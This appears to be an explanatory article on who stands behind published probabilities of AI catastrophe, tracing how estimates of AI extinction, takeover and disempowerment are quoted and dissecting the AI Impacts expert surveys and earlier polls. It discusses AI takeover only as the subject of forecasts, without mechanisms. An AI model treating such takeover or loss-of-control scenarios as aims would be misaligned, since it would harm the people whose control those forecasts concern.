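# Who stands behind published probabilities of AI catastrophe

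## What a published probability is and how to trace who gave it

A p(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The term began as an in-joke among AI researchers and in online discussion groups, and newspapers took it up in 2023. People who give a p(doom) don't all mean the same catastrophe. Company heads, academics, bloggers and a former US regulator have published one, while surveys and forecasting projects publish figures that combine many people's answers. Journalists, campaigners and officials quote these numbers as expert opinion.

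One such probability was reported around the world in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

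Hubinger offered that figure only as his own judgement. According to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, he also called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how a future system would kill everyone. The figure is also a lower bound, so someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both have written it.

Much of this was lost as the number spread. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and the reply spread with it. Life.ru's *«Может убить всех людей»* (2026), a Russian report, correctly called the figure a personal estimate. The page title above McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) said that a senior official "admits" the risk exceeds 10%, as though Hubinger had disclosed a measurement. Briefly's *Shut It Down*, from South Africa,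 wrongly called Hubinger a former employee. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) gave the deadline as 2030, a much stronger claim than the original, since a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Within a day, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, had cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*.

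### Similar figures, and lists of them

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon the same night but gave no number. He wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company. Three weeks later, in a video collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The Reuters report on the video, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, includes no date by which this would happen.

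Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the risk at 10–20% for some years. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* attached a period of three decades to that range. If Hubinger's 10% risk per decade stayed constant, it would compound to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), which is above the top of Hinton's range. The two estimates could still be consistent if most of the danger falls in the first ten years, but the percentages alone don't show whether it does.

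Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, shows how far apart two figures from one person can be. In May 2023 Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) had Christiano expecting, with that probability, an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The Independent's headline of the same day had a 50% chance of "doom". Neither paper had invented its number. Christiano had published a whole set of them the week before, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lays out:

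- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, of which 11 points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war
- 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up" its future within those ten years

The 46% includes the 22% for takeover and the 9% for mass death without a takeover. The remaining 15 percentage points cover futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. None of the three headline figures is a probability of extinction, because "most humans" meant more than half.

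Collections of such numbers tend to leave all this out. The best known is probably *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development. PauseAI's definition of doom includes extinction, the death of a large part of the population from an AI-designed weapon, and social collapse after a cyberattack. It warns readers that definitions differ and that people often leave out the time horizon, but it ranks everyone in a single column, along with the averages of several surveys and the risks of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumping. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* has a similar warning and a useful symbol beside people who build or fund the systems in question.

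Even a critic can make the same mistake. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and then lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, usually appears in these lists at 5–50%. The range comes from an interview on the discussion site LessWrong. TIME dates the interview to 2011, although at least one online list dates the answer to 2025. The interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI". Legg gave his answer for extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he doubted anybody had a good estimate.

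| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | all humans die | ten years from September 2026 | Axios |
| Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | none reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | three decades | The Conversation |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | Axios |
| Christiano | 46% | humanity's future irreversibly spoiled | ten years from the building of powerful AI | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
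| Legg | 5% to 50% | extinction, if AI is badly done | about a year from human-level AI | LessWrong interview, 2011 |

No two rows share both an event and a period, so an average of the column would not be the probability of anything.

### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Most published figures give the probability of one of three events. Extinction is the death of every human. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. In forecasting studies, catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the people alive, currently over 800 million, within about five years.

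If AI systems permanently took over the world's governments and armies but left people fed, housed and healthy, that would be disempowerment but not extinction. It would not be a catastrophe in the studies' sense either, because nobody would have died. An engineered disease that killed 15% of humanity in two years, after which societies recovered, would be a catastrophe but not extinction or disempowerment. Extinction could even happen without a catastrophe, if births dwindled over a century and the last generations died of old age.

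The probability depends heavily on which event is being estimated. In Christiano's breakdown, about half of the probability of a takeover comes from scenarios in which most people survive. Writers of headlines about Christiano's estimate counted these scenarios as "doom", but in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll of people who follow the subject closely on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of only 21 responses did not count disempowerment. Professionals also struggle to define the event. The forecasting researcher Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, on the same forum, described trying to write a question about "existential catastrophe" that included an unrecoverable dystopia. After interviewing experts, the team struggled to find satisfying criteria for deciding whether such a dystopia had occurred.

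Some writers avoid the problem by defining the term at the start. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Gowers also remarks that a 30% chance of this within five years is, in some circles, "not an extreme position". This describes other people's views, but a careless list-maker could easily record it as Gowers's own.

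### What a subjective probability is

The chance of dying in a plane crash comes from counting flights and deaths. There are no extinctions by AI to count, so a p(doom) has to be a subjective probability, a number from 0% to 100% for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Bets show what the number means. For example, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

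A person's subjective probabilities have to follow some rules to be consistent. Extinction by 2030 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2036, and extinction alone cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment together. Following these rules does not make an estimate right, because a person can follow all of them with an estimate of 1% or 90%.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and several of the people who supply the figures would not object much. According to Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano asked readers to treat the 2023 numbers as having half a significant figure, and admitted to saying 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another. Still, a probability that isn't based on a count of past cases is not necessarily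 worthless. People give probabilities for elections and wars, each of which happens only once, and over many such questions some forecasters prove reliably better than others. No comparable check exists for forecasts of extinction. Whether governments should disregard such numbers altogether is a separate dispute.

### Median and mean

When researchers ask many people for a probability, they summarize the answers in one figure, commonly the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers.

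If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 9%, the median and the mean are both 5%. If the last person answers 90% instead of 9%, the median stays at 5% because the middle answer hasn't changed, but the mean rises to 21.2%, which isn't close to anyone's answer.

The median can miss large changes in opinion. If the fourth person also moves, from 8% to 80%, two people in five now expect disaster, but the median stays the same. A reader who thought each of the five equally likely to have the right probability ought to adopt the mean. The median marks the middle of the group, and the gap between the two figures is a rough sign of how many people gave much higher estimates. The 5% that news reports often quote from surveys of AI researchers is a median.

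### What to ask about any published figure

The first step is to find out how many people the organisers invited, how many answered anything, how many saw this particular question, and how many answered it. If a survey reaches 2,000 people and 400 answer at least one question, the response rate, meaning the share of people successfully contacted who answered something, is 20%. Suppose the organisers have written several wordings of the question about extinction, known as question variants, and show each to a random part of the sample. If 100 people see one variant and 80 answer it, a headline about what "400 experts" think of that question rests on 80 people, or 4% of those the survey reached. If the people who replied worry more or less about AI than those who ignored the invitation, the result also has non-response bias, which a larger sample drawn in the same way would not fix.

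Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate. Nobody invited him to give it; he spoke because a colleague had resigned. Published figures also depend on how people were chosen. PauseAI's list includes only people willing to state a number, so it leaves out those who find the exercise meaningless. The Conversation picked five experts, three of whom said that AI poses no existential risk. Choosing one different expert could have reversed that majority. Interests matter too. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Hubinger posted, and critics took his warning for marketing. Axios reported that others thought it was a public relations blunder, which suggests that little can be inferred from the motive alone.

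The event and date attached to a probability come from the wording of the question, or from the speaker's own sentence if no question was asked. Headlines are a poor guide to either. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, mentions extinction, but the article quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which describes disempowerment and includes no number. Nolan compared Hubinger's 10% with a survey result of the same size, though the survey had asked about losing control of advanced AI and Hubinger was talking about the next ten years.

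Published probabilities are weaker evidence when the people giving them could see one another's answers. Hubinger and Marks both replied to Coxon in public and as recent colleagues, so their three statements are weaker evidence than three that strangers had reached separately. Hinton has been unusually open about this kind of influence. In a 2024 session with the AI evaluation group METR, he gave above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% as his figure after allowing for the opinions of others. Counting the 10–20% as a fresh opinion alongside those of Hinton's colleagues would count some of the colleagues twice.

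It also matters whether the forecasters have been right before on related questions. Some studies recruit superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts. Most of those forecasts were about geopolitics and came due within a few years, and skill at them may or may not carry over to an unprecedented technology. Legg's 2011 interview contains one forecast that will come due, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Success with that forecast would be little evidence for the 5–50% chance of extinction he gave in the same interview.

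Forecasts of extinction cannot build a track record, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0, and the second person does better. If humanity goes extinct, they would score 0.81 and 1, and the first would do better, but nobody would be alive to calculate the scores. Any score that can be calculated therefore favours the lowest forecast, even though the person who said 10% also thought survival was the most likely outcome. Forecasts of disempowerment are hardly easier to score, since an observer would have to establish that the loss of control was permanent. Survivors of a catastrophe could score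 the earlier forecasts of it.

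## The AI Impacts surveys: where the 5% and 10% figures come from

The most quoted figures for what AI researchers think about extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at the main AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from the 2022 survey, and headlines saying that researchers put the chance at 5% come from the 2023 survey. Both figures are medians that AI Impacts found, but they come from different questions, and neither question was about extinction alone.

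The 5% figure dates from 2016, when Grace and several co-workers surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The survey asked them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the same question had the same median in 2022 and 2023.

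### The claim that half of researchers see a 10% chance

"Extremely bad" could cover outcomes well short of extinction. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that she had added two more explicit questions because the old wording "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". The general question concerned the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", and the loss-of-control question concerned the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction". Both also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as an alternative to extinction, and neither gave a date.

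AI Impacts surveyed a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, leaving the other half for another team's survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some partial, from about 4,271 people contacted, a response rate of 17%. Of the respondents, 149 answered the general variant, with a median of 5%, and 162 answered the loss-of-control variant, with a median of 10%. The claim about "half of AI researchers" is based on the at least 81 of those 162 people who gave 10% or more.

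The claim reached a large audience in March 2023 through a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash that killed everyone. They attributed the corresponding estimate for AI to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". But the survey's 738 respondents were everyone who had answered any part of it. They also did not have to work for a leading company, or any company, since a single paper at either conference was enough for an invitation.

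Harris gave a shorter version in a presentation with Raskin. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes him as saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The phrase "our inability to control AI" shows that he was citing the loss-of-control variant, but he left out its mention of disempowerment. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey, five of them in The New York Times.

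Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* objected that so few people could not represent a field of hundreds of thousands, and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81. The count is right, but the claim had somewhat broader support than it suggests. Of the 559 people who answered the outcomes question, 48%, or about 268, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, although they were judging a vaguer event. But 25% gave it no chance, so a fair version of the aeroplane comparison would include a quarter of the engineers saying that the plane could not crash. Writers who quoted the 10% had also picked the higher of two medians.

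The higher median was for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, which cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Grace called the result "weirdly" high. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be due to chance, because different people had answered the two questions. Alternatively, it suggested, respondents might have been misled by the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find an event more probable when its description tells a plausible story.

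In 2023, AI Impacts repeated both questions with far more people and got the same medians, 5% and 10%, which made chance a less likely explanation for the difference. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%. Given how widely the answers varied, the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one as large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause therefore seems to have raised people's estimates, when logically it should have lowered them or left them unchanged.

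### From 20,066 addresses to a median of 5%

For the 2023 survey AI Impacts widened its search to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results in January 2024. In October 2025 the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which covers the 2022 survey as well. Between them the two versions show how the numbers shrank:

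- AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022.
- It found email addresses for 20,066 of them.
- Messages to 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459.
- 3,270 people opened the survey.
- 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.
- 1,321 answered the general variant of the extinction question.

The best-known 5% therefore comes from about 7% of the people AI Impacts reached. The other respondents saw either the loss-of-control variant or a new one, which repeated the general wording but added "within the next 100 years". Nobody saw more than one of the three.

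| Variant | Distinctive wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians make the answers to the two variants look further apart than they are. The median doubles from 5% in the general variant to 10% in the loss-of-control variant, but the share of people answering 10% or more rises by only four percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median falls close to the boundary between those who say 5% and those who say 10%, so a small shift in answers can double it.

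The mean for the general variant (16%) is more than three times the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. A headline giving the risk as 16% would have been as faithful to the data as the ones giving 5%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% as the mean, which hides this difference. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance of AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity, but AI Impacts had asked about loss of control separately, and there the median was 10%. AI Impacts was more careful in its own announcement, writing that the median respondent gave 5% or more to "human extinction or similar" and that between a third and a half gave at least 10%.

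The 5% covers human disempowerment as well as extinction, and nobody knows how much of it belongs to extinction. Grace (2025) concedes this in *FAQ*, a long defence of the surveys' methods, and thinks the share may be low. Some respondents wrote in about other risks, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about something other than extinction. She sensibly included disempowerment to cover every outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies.

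In 2023, 2,704 people answered the outcomes question, and their mean probability for an extremely bad outcome was 9%. This is well below the means for the three variants, even though largely the same people answered those and an extremely bad outcome sounds at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. The comparison isn't exact, since the outcomes question concerns only HLMI, but the format probably matters too. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for the worst one than people who give a single probability.

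Whether researchers seem to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023 also depends on the question. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the mean answers to the general and loss-of-control variants hardly changed.

### Whether only a few people answered

The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes. Answering every question would have taken far longer, so the survey software chose at random which questions each person saw. The people who saw one variant of a question should therefore resemble all the respondents, apart from chance differences. If 50% of a random group of 162 people give a probability of 10% or more, the share in the full group they were drawn from is likely to be within about eight percentage points of that. For a group of 1,321, the margin is less than three points.

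Grace replied in October 2025 that nearly everyone had answered some version of the question, though critics who saw 149 or 162 answers beside a total of 738 could easily conclude that most people had refused it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 97% of 2023 respondents answered the outcomes question and 95% answered one of the three variants. The published counts match the 95% figure, since 1,321, 661 and 655 add up to 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents.

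She also worked out a worst case, in which the people who dropped out or skipped the questions were the ones least worried about AI. Adding them at the bottom of the ranking would move the median down a few places, where the answer is still 5%. So the objection that only a few people answered does not hold for the 2023 survey.

But critics first made the charge about the 2022 survey, where they had a better case. Only 311 of the 738 respondents, or 42%, answered either of the explicit questions, because AI Impacts put those questions to only some of the sample. Only 76% answered the outcomes question, and 73% finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer the outcomes question would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%, or from about half to more than a third.

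The 2023 survey is better evidence for the 2022 claim than the 2022 survey was. Four times as many people answered the loss-of-control variant, few dropped out, and 51% of those who answered gave a probability of 10% or more. Stated accurately, the claim is that about half of the researchers who replied put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control at 10% or more.

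### The people who did not reply

Random assignment cannot correct for the 85% of researchers who received the 2023 invitation and did not take part. A worst-case calculation doesn't help either. If all the nonrespondents thought an extremely bad outcome was less than 5% likely, only about 9% of all the researchers contacted would have given 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents. Nobody thinks the nonrespondents are that uniform, but the survey answers cannot rule it out, so the case for trusting the survey has to be indirect.

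AI Impacts defends the response rate as normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with rates nearer 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey led from University College London had a 4% response rate. A normal rate does not rule out non-response bias, though.

The invitation gave people little chance to decide whether to take part based on their views on AI risk. It described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could have recognised Grace's name or her organisation, or followed links to the earlier surveys. Grace thinks the links gave little away, but the 2022 results page lists the 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" second in its summary. People could also open the survey and leave, as 492 did without answering anything. They could see three pages of questions before they had to respond,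 and only the third mentioned extinction.

AI Impacts offered researchers money to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial in which AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The first group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. $50 probably means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large company, which could help explain who replied.

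To see who tended to respond, the team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps matter little because the missing groups mostly held similar views. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% both for respondents from industry and for those from universities. It was 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia, so their underrepresentation would, if anything, have lowered the overall figure. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they are only about a tenth of the field.

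The comparison covers careers and demographics, though, not opinions. Two researchers of the same age, sex, country and citation count can disagree about whether AI could end humanity, and one of them may decline the survey for that reason. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research. Grace uses 10% as a rough figure for the share of non-respondents who stay away because of their opinions, but doubts the true share is that high.

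Suppose 10% of non-respondents boycotted the survey, that all of them would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. The boycotters would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. Including them would move the median to roughly the 45th percentile of the existing answers, which is also 5% according to Grace's worst-case calculation. The mean would fall by about a twelfth, but it would take a considerably larger boycott to change the headline median.

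### The same 5% from people who had hardly thought about it

Grace's strongest evidence against the idea that worried people inflated the result comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal", which AI Impacts had explained as having a particular interest. Respondents who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times) together had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%.

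The figure is still 5% when respondents with a strong or moderate interest in the subject are excluded. This is good evidence that it doesn't result from alarmed people choosing to take part, since someone who can't remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to raise the alarm about it.

It is much weaker evidence about AI. The people who keep the median at 5% in this test are the ones with the least basis for an estimate. For them, 5% may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The questionnaire encouraged quick answers. In 2022 AI Impacts told participants that it would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that machine-learning researchers do not behave in public as if half of them saw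 a 10% chance that their work will end in catastrophe. A commenter on the post doubted that the reported numbers are what researchers believe after taking everything into account.

Grace and colleagues say that respondents who had thought more were more pessimistic, but one of their tables overstates the difference. It shows 71% of this group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% cannot be right, because another table in the same paper gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, and if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the median must be above 10% too. The first table also has 41% as the more thoughtful group's figure for extremely *good* outcomes, so somebody most likely swapped the 41% and the 71%. If so, the two groups differ by seven percentage points, 41% against 34%, which fits the 38% for all respondents.

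Respondents who had thought more about the issue gave slightly higher estimates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about the arguments may make people more worried, or that worried people may spend more time thinking about them. Either way, the unchanged median shows that the survey did not simply collect the views of campaigners, and that the typical answer owes little to close study. Grace proposes using the survey, among other things, to refute the claim that no one in AI takes extinction seriously. It is therefore much better suited to that use than to measuring how likely extinction is.

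### Human-level AI in 2047, or in 2116

The surveys' timelines depend far more on wording than their extinction figures do. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would be feasible, meaning machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together.

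| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

For 2023 the first date comes from 1,714 people and the second from 774. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They point out that only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation had also first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job that seems hard to automate may lead people to give a later date. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to think about feasibility.

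The question format has a smaller effect. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in how many years HLMI would become that likely. It gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked how likely HLMI was within each. In 2023 the forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The gap was also 17 years in the 2022 survey (29 years against 46).

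The published date of 2047 combines the two formats. Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, so that F₁(t) is the first person's probability of HLMI by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on. It then averaged the curves of all n people:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

F(t) reaches 50% in 2047. That need not be a year that many respondents find likely. If half of them were certain of 2030 and half were certain of 2090, the average would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there for sixty years.

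The forecasts can also change quickly. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation moved by 48 years over the same fourteen months. By late 2026, AI researchers may no longer expect HLMI in 2047.

Grace and colleagues warn of signs that their respondents are "not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked". The respondents disagree so widely that most must be wrong, and small changes in wording change the answers a lot. The researchers also mention another team's experiment, in which a different format cut the public's estimates of extinction risk almost a million-fold.

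They defend the surveys on the grounds that AI researchers know the technology better than most people do, and that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes a good one. Averaging works when people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. It does not remove an error caused by wording, because the wording pushes everyone who reads the question in the same direction. Averaging hundreds of answers to each question did not remove the 69-year gap.

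### Criticism from inside the field

Several researchers invited to take the 2023 survey criticised it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from harms AI is already causing.

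Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the outcomes question but not to the three extinction variants, which don't require respondents to assume HLMI. People who doubt that it will ever exist could have answered 0%. His refusal to take part is a bigger problem for AI Impacts, because it is a clear case of a prominent researcher declining because of his opinions. Van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism is fair, but the one variant that names a cause, loss of control, got the higher median, so a more specific question would not necessarily have produced a lower number.

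Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and suspected the survey would attract junior people with less email to answer. The comparison with non-respondents supports this suspicion.

AI Impacts says that seniority had little effect on opinions. That is true when seniority is measured by citations, since 59% of respondents with more than 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. But the share fell with experience, to 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. The median for the most experienced group was therefore below 5%. Nobody has shown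 how authors at the ethics conferences would have answered.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told the magazine that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the field's agenda. Grace answered that her colleagues' beliefs about the risk vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting extinction. In the *FAQ* she added that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder.

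Funding can influence which questions an organisation asks, and a group with other backers might have asked less about extinction. It is harder to see how funding could have changed the answers, since the team registered its analysis plan in advance and has published the questions and the anonymised data. Van Erven and Dietterich give reasons to doubt that the numbers mean much, but none of the critics shows that a fairer survey would have produced lower numbers, as the magazine claims in its headline.

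### The missing 2024 survey

AI Impacts carried out a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026, whereas the 2023 results came out within three months. Grace's *FAQ* of October 2025 describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". She has released only small pieces of material from the survey, such as the twelve explanations from people who declined.

The newest published answers from AI Impacts date from October 2023. A 2026 news report that says AI researchers "think" there is a 5% chance of extinction is therefore describing what some of them guessed three years earlier.

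## Other surveys of experts: how the answer changes with who is asked

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Other surveys have asked similar questions of staff at AI safety organisations, guests at a summit on existential risk and the audience of a public lecture, and the groups' medians range from 5% to about 50%. Some of that spread comes from the wording of the questions, but much of it comes from how the organisers found respondents.

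### Early polls, and one questionnaire sent to four groups

Researchers were polling one another about this risk long before the term "p(doom)" existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

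Percentages came later, in an informal survey about disasters before 2100, taken at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported a median of 5% for superintelligent AI killing everyone. The medians for extinction were also 5% through weapons built with molecular nanotechnology but 1% through nuclear war, so this group feared speculative technologies more than existing ones. The 5% for AI happens to match AI Impacts' later figure, but it is much weaker evidence because Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered and left out blanks, some of which they warned might have meant zero.

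Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, is more useful because they sent the same questions to four groups. They asked people to assume that machines will one day carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts' HLMI. The question had the same five-outcome format as AI Impacts' later one, with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" as the worst outcome.

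| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
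| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The mean was four times as high in the most worried group as in the least worried one. More pessimistic groups also had higher response rates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so their members knew who was asking, and they replied far more often.

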